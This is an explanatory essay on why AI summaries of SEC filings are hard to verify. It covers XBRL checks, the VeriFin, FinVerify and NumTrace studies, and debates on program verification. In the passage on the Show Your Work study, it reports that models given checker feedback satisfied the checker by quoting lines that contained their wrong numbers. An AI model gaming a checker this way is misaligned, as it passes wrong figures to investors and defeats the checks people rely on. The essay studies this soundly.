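# Verifying AI outputs when the instruction is in natural language: the case of financial filing summaries

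## What would it mean to verify a summary of a financial filing?

Verifying an AI system's output means establishing that it meets the requirements of the task. For some tasks a program can do this completely, by running software against its tests or checking a mathematical proof line by line. But most instructions to large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a written request) are in ordinary language, which rarely specifies what makes an answer correct. The summary of a company's financial report is a useful case because the report mixes exact, regulated numbers with managers' prose, and because investors act on what they read in it.

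### Filings and the people who read them

A filing is a report that a listed company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets. Most US public companies file an annual report on Form 10-K and, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year, a shorter report on Form 10-Q.

The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, goes through the contents item by item. A 10-K first describes the business, including its main products, subsidiaries and markets. It then lists risk factors, generally in order of importance, followed by significant lawsuits. Later items cover the company's exposure to interest rates, currencies and commodity prices, as well as executive pay and material contracts. The 10-Q has fewer items but also contains financial statements, legal proceedings and risk factors.

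The financial statements and management's discussion are the parts of a filing that matter most for a summary. The financial statements are the income statement, balance sheet, statement of cash flows and statement of stockholders' equity, with explanatory notes. US companies prepare them under a common set of accounting rules, and an independent accountant audits those in the 10-K. The numbers also carry machine-readable tags, known as XBRL, which make some automatic checks possible. In the discussion section, management explains the results in prose, including material changes since the earlier period, the estimates behind the figures, and any known trend or uncertainty that could materially affect results. In law and accounting, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

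The law forbids companies to make materially false or misleading statements in these documents, or to omit material information that readers need in order not to be misled by the rest. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify the filing's accuracy, but the SEC does not vouch for it. Comparing a summary with a filing can therefore establish, at most, that the summary follows the filing, not that the company told the truth.

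Few people read these documents from end to end. A 10-K is commonly about 100 pages long, according to the accounting education website AccountingCoach. Kiplinger's *Our 10-K Cheat Sheet* advises investors to concentrate on a few key sections and skim the rest. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, cites SEC chair Paul Atkins's figure of approximately 4,700 exchange-listed companies. At 100 pages each, their annual reports would total about 470,000 pages a year, though this is a rough estimate because non-US companies usually report on other forms.

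The readers of these filings include private investors and the analysts, advisers and financial planners who work for them. Their reliance on the reports became visible in 2026, when the SEC proposed letting companies replace the quarterly 10-Q with a half-yearly Form 10-S (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute objected, warning of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, 2026). In late November, A&O Shearman still described the change as a proposal.

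Language models suit this demand because a user can paste in a whole filing, add a one-sentence instruction and have a readable paragraph within seconds. Nobody has to write a program or decide in advance which facts the paragraph should contain, but this convenience also makes the paragraph difficult to check.

### What a specification is

A specification is a statement of what an output must be like to count as correct. Verifying an output means checking whether it satisfies a specification. The same summary can satisfy one specification and fail another, so the question "is this summary correct?" has no answer until somebody supplies the specification. A formal specification is written in a language with exact rules of meaning, so that a program can decide or prove whether an output meets it.

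*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of specification. A *statement specification* describes what a task should accomplish, and a *solution specification* describes how to tell whether an output accomplishes it. In ordinary software development, a requirements document is the statement specification and a set of tests is the solution specification. In a formal system such as Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, the developer states the requirement in exact notation, and a proof that the code meets it serves as the solution specification.

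For a few tasks, the instruction also supplies the test. Stoica and colleagues give the example "solve x³ − x = 0", where anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting it for x. With x = 1, the left side is 1 − 1 = 0, so 1 is a solution. With x = 2, it is 8 − 2 = 6, so 2 is not. The checker doesn't need to know how the answer was found or rely on opinion.

Even in this example, substitution shows that each proposed value is right but not that the list of values is complete. A student who answers only "x = 1" passes the test but has missed 0 and −1. A cubic equation has at most three solutions, so once three different values have passed, the list is complete. No comparable theorem gives the number of facts that a summary of a filing must contain.

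Other requests are more ambiguous than the equation. "Which is the longest river in the world?" is a clear question, but the person who asks it probably cannot tell that "the Mississippi" is a wrong answer, so Stoica and colleagues count its statement specification as unambiguous and its solution specification as ambiguous. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" is unclear as a question too, because there is a Venice in California and a Paris in Texas, and the traveller may be driving or flying. A few more words would make the question clear. They think the same is not true of a request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style, since the user may not know what a good poem looks like before seeing one.

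"Summarise this filing faithfully" shares something with each of these requests. It is vague because the user has not said who will read the summary, for what decision, at what length, or whether it should include last year's figures. The user could easily add some of this, as with Venice and Paris, by writing "in 200 words, for a bank that is considering a loan". The word "faithfully" is harder to define. It could reasonably mean that the summary contains no claim the filing does not support and gives its reader no false impression of the filing. That is a fairly good statement specification, but it depends on a reader's impression of a document, which a program cannot compute from the two texts by any agreed rule.

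The request contains no criteria for judging whether the job was done. A longer instruction does not change this by itself: "include all significant risks" gives the model more detail about the task but leaves the checker to decide which risks are significant. Stoica and colleagues also point out that a specification assumes somebody who can interpret it. A user who submits an equation can presumably check the solution by substituting a number, but a user who asks for a summary often wants to avoid reading the filing, and so lacks the knowledge needed to check the summary. Stoica and colleagues observe that people usually end up evaluating the output in applications of this kind, because the task description omits essential context.

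### An invented example

The following company and its figures are invented. Suppose that its quarterly filing establishes four facts:

- Revenue rose from $500 million to $560 million.
- Of the $560 million, $45 million came from a one-time licence settlement.
- A customer that accounts for 31% of revenue has not renewed a contract that ends in March.
- The company expects to meet its loan covenant, a condition that a lender attaches to a loan and whose breach may allow the lender to demand early repayment.

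A language model, asked to summarise the filing faithfully, returns one sentence: "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million, and the company expects to meet its loan covenant."

Both statements are true. Revenue rose 12%, from $500 million to $560 million, and management did report that expectation about the covenant. Yet $45 million of the $60 million increase came from a payment that will not recur. Without it, revenue would have been $515 million and growth 3%. The summary also doesn't mention the customer, although the company may lose nearly a third of its revenue after March. Someone who reads only the summary will probably think that the company is growing quickly and has its debts under control, whereas the filing shows slow growth and serious uncertainty about next year.

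Both gaps are omissions of facts that the filing establishes and the reader needs. The summary passes if the specification requires the filing to support every statement in it, but fails if the specification requires that the reader come away with no false picture. Few analysts would probably dispute that failure.

Any summary this short must leave things out, and the sentence would be a fair answer if the user had asked only for the headline revenue figure and the company's position on its covenant. But most people would not read the original request that way. A user's intent is what they want, including what the instruction leaves unsaid. A user who wants a headline and a lender about to extend credit could both write "summarise this filing faithfully", and the sentence serves the first much better than the second.

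### Hard to specify, expensive to check, hard to judge

People often call tasks like this "hard to verify". The phrase covers at least three properties, and a task can have any one of them without the others.

A task may be hard to specify. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. They take this distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as drawing a conclusion from a research paper or identifying the objects in a picture, has no clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about an output.

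Bowkis and colleagues include the picture because the criterion is hard to write down, even though people rarely disagree about whether a photograph contains a bus. Almost anyone can recognise a bus at a glance, but nobody can easily specify which arrangements of coloured dots amount to one. A person's verdict on the task is quick and dependable.

How much work it takes to check an answer is a separate question from how clearly a correct answer is defined. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of solving various tasks with the effort of checking them. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that someone proposes in five words may need years of testing. Adding two 900-digit numbers shows most clearly that the two questions are separate, because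 the right answer is exactly defined, yet checking it takes about as much work as doing the sum.

Preparation can make verification faster. Wei notes that an answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem, and that good test cases spare a programmer from reading the code. Likewise, an analyst who has read a filing once and written down its main facts could quickly check ten summaries of it. But the analyst first has to decide which facts are the main ones, and that decision is fuzzy. Any mistake in the list will affect all ten checks.

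Finally, a task may be hard for people to judge. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Adding reviewers would have helped little, because they would have shared the error. The institute's researchers are concerned with how such errors would affect AI safety research, but tasks in other fields can be hard to supervise for the same reason.

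How hard it is to judge a summary depends a good deal on who is judging. Bowkis and colleagues describe tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot, and propose using them as test cases because the expert's verdict can serve as the correct answer. The invented summary seems to be such a task. A credit analyst with the filing open would notice the missing customer within minutes, but a private investor with only the summary could not, because a summary can read fluently and have correct figures even when it omits something important.

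The three properties also apply unevenly within a single sentence. "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million" is crisp, and checking it takes two figures and one division. Whether the sentence should have mentioned the settlement is fuzzy, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. Finding the settlement may mostly take time, if the company disclosed it in a note many pages from the revenue line. A faster search would help the checker find the note, but the checker would still have to judge whether a $45 million payment is important enough to displace something else from a one-sentence summary.

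## Which errors in a summary can a program catch?

A program can check most of the numbers in a filing summary against the XBRL tags in the filing. The words around the numbers are harder to check. A correctly copied figure is still misleading if the summary attributes it to the wrong year or the wrong line of the accounts. In 2026, researchers measured how often language models make this mistake.

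### What a filed number carries with it

On the printed page, "560" is three digits in a table. A reader learns what they mean from the row label, the column heading and a note such as "in millions" at the top. XBRL stores this information with the number itself. XBRL International, the organisation behind the standard, defines a fact as a value reported against a concept, such as profit or assets, together with the company, period, unit and any other details that identify it uniquely. The revenue fact in the invented example would have these parts:

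- Concept: revenue
- Company: the one that submitted the filing
- Period: the three months of the latest quarter
- Unit: US dollars
- Value: 560,000,000

Dimensions are further details that can restrict a fact to one region or one part of the business. A program can use them to distinguish European revenue from the company's total revenue even if both rows of the printed table have the same label.

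Companies also file calculation relationships, which define how some totals are computed from their parts, as in XBRL International's example "Gross Profit = Revenue – Cost of Sales". Software can recompute the total and flag a mismatch. The SEC's filing manual, as XBRL US (2012) quotes it, requires a calculation relationship wherever a statement shows two or more items with their total, but many filings at that time had incomplete ones.

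Figures rounded to the nearest million may not add up exactly, and the original XBRL rules raised a warning each time this happened. A 2023 revision allows for rounding but can still produce false alarms when a report contains only some of a total's components. XBRL International therefore advises regulators not to require reports to be free of inconsistencies. According to its *Requirements for Calculations 1.1*, calculation relationships connect only facts for the same period, so a company can file the rule for its gross profit this quarter but not a rule for how much revenue grew since last year.

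### Checking the 12%

The claim "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million" is therefore one that no filed rule covers, although both of its inputs are filed facts. A program could check it as follows:

1. Find the fact for total revenue in the latest quarter: $560 million. This matches the summary.
2. Find the fact for total revenue in the quarter used for comparison: $500 million.
3. Compute the growth: (560 − 500) / 500 = 60 / 500 = 0.12, or 12%.
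4. Compare the result with the claim. A figure rounded to a whole percentage should lie within half a percentage point of the true one, so any growth from 11.5% to 12.5% would pass.

Only the third step is pure arithmetic. The second depends on a convention, because "rose" does not specify which earlier quarter to compare against. Analysts usually compare a quarter with the same quarter a year before, which removes seasonal effects. If the company had earned $550 million in the previous quarter, growth since then would be 1.8%, and a program that used this comparison would reject a correct sentence.

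The check also tests only what the sentence contains, so it gives the same result whether or not $45 million of the revenue came from a one-time settlement. It can't verify the other half of the summary, that the company expects to meet its loan covenant. XBRL can tag a whole passage of prose as one fact, called a text block. The tag may help a program find the right passage, but the program still has to compare the summary's prose with the filing's.

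### Accept, reject or abstain

Several systems now do this kind of check automatically. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) starts with a question, such as what Apple's total operating expenses were in the 2025 financial year, and a language model's answer. A second language model call turns the question into a plan that lists the quantities, period, unit and formula. Conventional software then matches each quantity to a filed fact. If the planning model extracted a different value from the one the company filed, the system normally uses the filed value.

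The program must also get the formula from a source other than the answer it is checking. VeriFin looks for it in the wording of the question, the company's calculation relationships, a register of standard financial measures and the text of the filing. Apple reported $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, so the answer should be their sum, $62,151 million.

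The final comparison goes to Z3, a solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. For the invented summary, the conditions would be:

- earlier revenue = 500
- latest revenue = 560
- growth = (latest revenue − earlier revenue) / earlier revenue
- growth lies within 0.005 of 0.12

All four conditions can hold together, so the system accepts the claim. If the figure were 15% instead of 12%, the conditions would conflict and the system would reject the claim. If the system cannot find a required fact or an authorised formula, it abstains. A calculator could handle arithmetic this simple, but Z3 can also list the conflicting conditions, which helps a person see why an answer failed.

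Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six language models to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. In one combination, where Qwen3-30B answered 600 questions, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while an LLM judge (a language model asked to assess the answers) accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. VeriFin's advantage almost disappeared when GPT-5.5, a stronger model, answered the same questions, and the judge accepted only one wrong answer.

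The perfect record calls for caution. The 600 questions, which make up the XBRLFiling benchmark, come from the calculation relationships that companies file, which VeriFin also uses as a source of formulas. Of the 59 measures in VeriFin's register, 19 are specific to FinanceBench, another of the three question sets. In two of the combinations, VeriFin accepted only ten correct answers, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision extends down to 69%. It also left many answers undecided, including 80 to 152 of the 403 in the third set, depending on the model.

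### The errors that FinVerify looks for

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined financial agents' errors before choosing which checks to use. An agent here is a language model that searches documents and runs calculations over several steps. The researchers took the 190 runs marked incorrect in a public dataset of 357 and assigned each to one of five categories.

| Category | Kind of error | Number | Share of 190 |
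|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | Evidence is missing, wrong or does not support the answer | 145 | 76.3% |
| Financial-model fidelity | Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Comparability | Companies, units, measures or accounting bases do not match | 8 | 4.2% |
| Temporal integrity | Wrong, outdated or not yet available period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Accounting integrity | Error in arithmetic, sign or an accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

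For example, one agent took Walmart figures from the wrong table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. Another, asked how Citibank's pension expense responds to lower interest rates, correctly computed −27 + 21 = −6 but described the result as a $6 million increase. A third compared Walmart's figure for 2025 with Tesla's for 2024.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, assigned each label in a single call, and no human validated the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain. But there were 145 source errors and only two arithmetic errors, and a fair amount of mislabelling would not reverse that difference. Repeating an agent's calculations would catch very few of its mistakes.

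FinVerify prepares the evidence with a language model and judges it with fixed rules. In the standard version, one call to the model identifies the measure in question and the calculation behind the answer. For each number in the calculation, the model must supply a word-for-word quote from the evidence, along with the period, unit, scale, company and accounting basis. Software discards any quote that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the number.

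Fixed rules then determine which of the five kinds of check apply. For example, every numerical answer needs a source check, but publication dates are checked only if the question sets a cut-off date. FinVerify accepts an answer if it passes every applicable check, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. An answer with a correct sum but a missing source is therefore not accepted. The language model plays no part in the verdict.

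The paper works through a question about Texas Instruments' total current assets in 2025. The answer being checked was $8,946 million, the sum of four items (3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102). All four figures were genuine, from the right period and correctly added, but the answer left out inventory of $4,804 million. The company's own calculation relationship includes inventory, which brings the total to $13,750 million. Z3 found the conditions incompatible and FinVerify rejected the answer. The program could catch the omission because the company had filed a list of what the total must include, but nobody files a list of what a summary must include.

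The same example shows that these systems require more exact figures than a summary usually contains. The paper's formula allows the answer to differ from the correct total by at most $1.375 million. A summary that sensibly rounded the total to $13.8 billion would be off by $50 million and fail.

### How FinVerify compares with an LLM judge

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify and an LLM judge on five sets of answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Coverage is the share of answers on which the system reaches a decision, and decision accuracy is the share of those decisions that are right. The table lists FinVerify's figure first and the judge's second.

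| Benchmark (number of answers) | Precision | Decision accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning (357) | 76.7% / 56.4% | 70.3% / 62.9% | 81.2% / 99.7% |
| FinQA (600) | 89.0% / 85.2% | 81.6% / 37.7% | 86.2% / 96.0% |
| TAT-QA (600) | 92.1% / 93.1% | 90.0% / 40.7% | 93.5% / 99.2% |
| FinanceBench-67 (67) | 87.9% / 69.7% | 80.0% / 52.2% | 74.6% / 100% |
| XBRLFiling (600) | 99.8% / 98.4% | 97.0% / 58.0% | 99.3% / 99.5% |

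FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where it could recompute nearly every answer from filed facts. It accepted one wrong answer out of 600 and rejected 17 of the 501 correct answers. On the same answers, VeriFin accepted no wrong ones but rejected 46 correct ones.

The results were weaker where the evidence was only a passage of text and a table, as in FinQA and TAT-QA. Accepting every answer without checking would have been right 83.9% and 90.9% of the time on these two sets, slightly more often than FinVerify was. Agent Finance Reasoning, whose long analytical answers most resemble a summary, was harder still. FinVerify accepted 90 of those answers, 21 of which were wrong. It also rejected 65 correct answers, while the judge rejected 12. The researchers drew their five categories from this dataset, so performance on unfamiliar material could be worse.

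The comparison also put the judge at a disadvantage. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 with a single fixed prompt, and it did not have the full filings that FinVerify used on three of the five sets. Its low accuracy came mostly from rejecting correct answers, including 247 on XBRLFiling. A stronger model with the same documents as FinVerify might have done much better, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this would have been a fairer test.

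### The right number in the wrong place

If most errors concern a number's source and meaning rather than its digits, a useful test should score the two separately. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) did this in *NumTrace* by putting 540 questions about 2,163 SEC documents to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their value check tests whether the digits match the cited source and the arithmetic is right. Their binding check tests whether the number belongs to the company, concept, period, unit and scope that the answer gives it. They call a number that passes only the value check "right number, wrong account".

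One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which a filing lists as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A program that only searched the source for "256" would have accepted the answer.

Errors of this kind affected 5.3% of the numbers the researchers could score for GPT-6 Astra, 6.2% for Claude and 14.9% for DeepSeek. They made up 68% to 82% of each model's failures. Most came from reports of investment managers' shareholdings, which have complicated rules for adding up a group's holdings. On ordinary financial statements, the subject of most filing summaries, the rates were 0.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 1.8% for Claude and 5.4% for DeepSeek.

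Those rates are for single numbers, and a summary may contain many. If errors occurred independently, a summary with 20 numbers would have at least one in the wrong place about 13% of the time at GPT-6 Astra's rate, 30% at Claude's and 67% at DeepSeek's. These estimates are rough, because errors tend to cluster and the models in the test had to find their evidence through a limited search tool.

Part of the pattern also follows from how the checks are defined. The value check ignores scale, so a model that reads dollars as thousands of dollars passes it but fails the binding check. Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs is counted the same way. Excluding cases where only the computed result was wrong, "right number, wrong account" errors still make up 54% to 72% of the remaining failures.

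*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) found a similar weakness in the safeguard of making the model quote its source. The study's benchmark, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions on 90 recent filings. Ten small open models had to give each number with its scale, the page it came from and a word-for-word quote. A program checked whether the model had received that page, whether the quote appeared on it and whether the number appeared in the quote.

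Depending on the model and the set-up, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 gave a wrong value and still passed every check. In the plain set-up, where each model answered once without extended reasoning, 57% of these errors involved scale or units. In another 30%, the model took a figure from the wrong period or column of the right line, and in the remaining 13% it gave a figure for the wrong item. For example, when asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, one model quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145.

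When an answer failed a check, the program told the model which check it had failed and asked again. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. A model can satisfy the checker by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Extended reasoning reduced the number of wrong answers that passed for all five of the ranked models that offered it.

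Nandula's models have between 7 and 21 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading systems, so the rates are weak evidence about how often those systems make errors. The study has not been peer reviewed, and an AI assistant did the quality control on the questions. However, the check has the same weakness with any model, because an answer can come from the wrong column even when the quote is genuine and contains the right digits. Nandula suggests that a stronger checker should also require the column heading and the statement of units. Comparing the answer with the tagged fact for the correct period would also have exposed the Bank of America error, but the program would first have to know which period was correct.

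### Which fact is the sentence about?

In all of these experiments, the program receives a question that names the company and measure to look for, and usually the period. A summary comes without a question, so a checker has to infer from each sentence which fact the writer meant.

One question in the NumTrace study asked how much debt ExxonMobil had at the end of 2024 and how much of it was due within one year. GPT-6 Astra gave the total and added that it included $4.89 billion of long-term debt due within one year. The scorer marked this as the right number in the wrong place, because all debt due within one year came to $4.955 billion, including $63 million of bank loans. The figure is the wrong answer to the question, but the same sentence would be true in a summary, because ExxonMobil did report $4.89 billion of long-term debt due within one year.

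In FinVerify and VeriFin, a language model makes this kind of decision before the exact checks begin. FinVerify's software can confirm that a quote exists, but Guan and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that the model attached the right period, unit or other details to it. They did not measure how often those details were wrong. Hall and colleagues traced some of VeriFin's false rejections to the same step. In two of these cases, the solver reasoned correctly but was solving the wrong problem. In one, the system checked a correct answer for 2025 against facts for 2026. In the other, it mistook the net value of a company's property and equipment for the gross value and subtracted depreciation that did not apply.

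Those mistakes led to the rejection of correct answers, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. A wrong answer could be accepted if the model that writes the summary and the model that prepares the check misread a sentence in the same way. If both mistook the 2026 figures for the 2025 figures, every later step would confirm the error. None of VeriFin's accepted answers was known to be wrong, so this may be rare when the question is explicit, but a summary gives the checking model less information to work from.

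A checker that uses fixed rules instead of a language model can also make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used such a program to match each number in an answer to the fact it described. They first inspected a sample of 224 apparent failures by Claude and found that 172 were mistakes by the program. Correcting the program raised Claude's pass rate on the binding check from 70.8% to 93.8% for the same answers. A financial analyst later reviewed 360 numbers from all three models and estimated that about a fifth of the remaining binding failures were also the program's errors.

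The invented summary is comparatively easy to check, because "revenue" corresponds to a standard concept and $560 million appears in the accounts. "Underlying revenue rose 3%" would be harder. It would be accurate if "underlying" means excluding the licence settlement, but the company may not have filed a fact for revenue on that basis. No general rule determines which payments count as underlying, so someone would have to decide what to subtract before a program could do the subtraction.

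### From 43.3% to "the majority"

Guan and colleagues describe an agent error in which a checkable number leads to a judgement within a few words. The agent had to describe when Apple's lease payments fall due. It reported that 43.3% of the obligations fall due more than five years ahead, wrongly called this the majority, and concluded that the schedule "minimizes near-term liquidity pressure" (the risk of running short of cash soon).

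A program can recompute the 43.3% by dividing the payments due after five years by the total. If "the majority" is defined as more than half, the program can also reject that description, because the other 56.7% falls due within five years. The definition matters because companies usually list lease payments separately for each of the next five years and then give a single figure for everything later. That last figure could easily be the largest in the table yet less than half of the total, and a careless writer might still call it the majority.

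The conclusion about liquidity has no such definition. Whether lease payments put pressure on a company depends on how much falls due in the next year or two, how much cash the company has and what else it owes. For a company with very large cash reserves, the conclusion could be true whatever the lease schedule, even though the agent's reason for it was wrong. A program could divide next year's lease payments by available cash, but someone would have to choose that ratio and decide what level counts as pressure. FinVerify includes wrong interpretations in its category of financial-model errors, but its rules for that category only compare a calculation with a standard definition or one given in the question, so they can't check the word "minimizes", which doesn't specify a calculation.

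## Why can a faithful summary not be formally specified?

If someone defined "faithful" as precisely as "more than half", a program could check a whole summary against that definition. There are several natural definitions to try, and the invented example is enough to test them.

### Copied sentences and matching numbers

A text search can check in a fraction of a second whether every sentence of a summary appears word for word in the filing, but a rule requiring this would accept some misleading summaries and reject some good ones. Suppose the filing contains "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million" on one page and "The company expects to meet its loan covenant" on another. A summary made of those two sentences passes, and it misleads its reader as before. "Without a one-time settlement, revenue grew 3%" is accurate and useful, but it fails unless the company happened to write that sentence.

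Another rule could require every number to match a filed fact or follow from filed facts by arithmetic. The invented summary passes this rule too. So does "The company had an excellent quarter", because it contains no numbers.

### Claims that the filing entails

A more promising rule is that the filing must entail every claim in the summary, meaning that each claim must be true if the filing is. Formal logic defines this exactly, saying that a set of formulas entails a formula c if every interpretation that makes all of them true also makes c true. For example, the two revenue figures and the definition of growth together entail the 12%.

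The prose of a filing doesn't come with formulas. Suppose the sentence about the covenant continued with "assuming that our largest customer renews". Does the filing still entail that the company expects to meet its covenant? One analyst could say yes, because management does expect it. Another could say no, because management has only described what happens if the customer renews. A logician can write down either reading:

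- If the formula is "management expects the company to meet the covenant", the claim follows at once.
- If the formula is "if the customer renews, management expects the company to meet the covenant", the claim doesn't follow without the further premise that the customer renews.

Both results are exact, but choosing between the formulas requires interpreting an English sentence. Language models can now attempt to translate such sentences into formulas, but they have to make the same choice.

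Even if everyone agreed on which claims the filing entails, the invented summary would pass, because the filing supports both of its statements. The rule requires only that the filing entail every claim in the summary. Because it tests claims one at a time, a summary that passes will still pass after a claim is deleted. For example, deleting the settlement and the customer from an accurate summary of all four facts leaves the misleading sentence, which passes. An empty page also passes. The rules about copying and numbers have the same form, so better searching or arithmetic would never enable them to detect an omission.

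### Facts that the summary must cover

To catch omissions, a definition has to set a requirement for the summary as a whole. It could list types of statement and require the summary to cover every sentence in the filing that belongs to one of them. Suppose the list contains changes in revenue, one-time items, customers that account for more than 10% of revenue, and loan covenants. The invented summary now fails, as it should, because it leaves out the settlement and the customer.

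The list of required items works so well because its author already knew what was wrong with the summary. A summary of a drug company's filing could omit that the company's only product has just failed a trial and still pass. Adding "failed trials" to the list would catch that omission but not other companies' important omissions, and a list long enough to cover every company would require a summary nearly as long as the filing.

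A program can apply a numerical threshold, but whoever chooses the threshold is deciding what is important. If the summary must report every item larger than 5% of revenue, it must report the $45 million settlement, which is 8% of $560 million. It could leave out a $20 million settlement, which would be less than 4% of revenue, even though that settlement would account for a third of the $60 million increase. A threshold of 5% of the increase would include it, but in a quarter when revenue rose by only $1 million, the summary would have to report every item above $50,000. The legal test of materiality also requires a judgment about what is important, because it refers to a reasonable investor and so depends on a reader.

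### A decision that stays the same

The last candidate defines faithfulness by the reader's decision. Let d be the rule a particular reader uses to turn a text into a decision. A summary s of a filing F is faithful for that reader if d(s) = d(F), that is, if the reader makes the same decision after reading either text.

The definition is incomplete until somebody names the reader, because different readers can reach different verdicts on the same sentence, and both verdicts can seem right. The invented summary is unfaithful for a credit officer who would lend based on it but not after reading the filing. It is faithful for a journalist who only wants to know whether reported revenue grew by more than 10%.

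Requiring every possible reader to make the same decision from the summary as from the filing is too strict, because only a summary from which the whole filing could be reconstructed would pass. If two different filings could lead to the same summary, some possible reader would approve a loan based on one and refuse it based on the other. That reader can make only one decision from the summary, so it must be wrong for at least one of the filings. Requiring the same decision from at least one reader would let every summary pass, because a reader who never lends to anybody makes the same decision from any summary as from the filing.

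Fixing the reader leaves two further difficulties. First, a false summary can pass. A credit officer who would refuse the loan after reading the filing would also refuse it after reading a summary that falsely reports a collapse in revenue. Adding the rule about entailment would exclude that summary, but we would again have to specify what an English sentence entails. Second, no credit officer has written down the decision rule d. If one had, a program could apply it directly to the filing, and the officer wouldn't need a summary.

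### What a proof compares

Computer scientists argued about a similar gap long before language models existed. In the late 1960s Tony Hoare described a formal logic for reasoning about programs. According to Communications of the ACM, he hoped that once people had mathematically proved a program, its compiler and its hardware correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

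*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is a well-known attack on this programme. Most of the paper is about how people come to believe things. Mathematicians trust a theorem after many of them have read the proof, retold it and used the result, but nobody will ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. According to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, the paper led to cuts in the field's funding and discouraged students from entering it.

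The paper also contains a shorter argument that applies directly to summaries. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. De Millo and colleagues thought this self-evident and were surprised to find it controversial. Their paper opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asks how someone proposing a precise definition of logical correctness intends to show that it is the same as Rosser's vague intuitive feeling for it. The same question arises for each definition of "faithful" above, and nobody can answer it with a proof, because a proof needs a formal statement on both sides.

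The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith developed the point in a talk at a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a hypothetical program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification is "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C". The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then enters 14, and the program returns 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The proof is sound, but the specification left out the requirement that neither factor be 1. Even with that requirement added, a program could still return −1 and −14.

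Smith concludes that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the specification and the program, are compatible. He proposes calling this "relative consistency". A failed proof alone gives no reason to trust the specification over the program.

The factoring specification can be fixed to everyone's satisfaction by requiring both factors to be whole numbers greater than 1 and the program to report when no such pair exists. Smith's other example, a contract for a refrigerator, cannot be fixed this way. The buyer might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power limit of 200 watts, a cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms, as could a machine that flings objects across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The contract can also be too strict, because a good refrigerator will miss its temperature range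 if the owner unplugs it or puts a working toaster inside. People manage with such contracts by reading them with common sense. Defining a faithful summary is more like writing the refrigerator contract than fixing the factoring specification, because each correction rules out one bad summary and leaves others that nobody has thought of.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). According to *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise's account of the dispute that followed, Fetzer accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract. But he argued that a running program is part of a physical machine, and that people can know how a machine will behave only through experience, which never gives mathematical certainty. He concluded that nobody can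 guarantee a program's performance by proof, and that there is little to gain from trying.

Verification researchers objected strongly. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) replied that they aimed to predict what programs do with high accuracy, as in a physical science. They argued that anyone who denies that a Boolean function describes a physical logic gate must also deny that mathematics can usefully describe anything real. Dobson and Randell blamed both sides. They thought that supporters of verification had oversold it and that Fetzer had asked too much of a proof, which counts as evidence for a program by ruling out certain kinds of error. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, later offered a short refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that if the specification is logically equivalent to "true",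 a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. Program verification is therefore possible in at least this case, although it is worthless there because every program meets such a specification.

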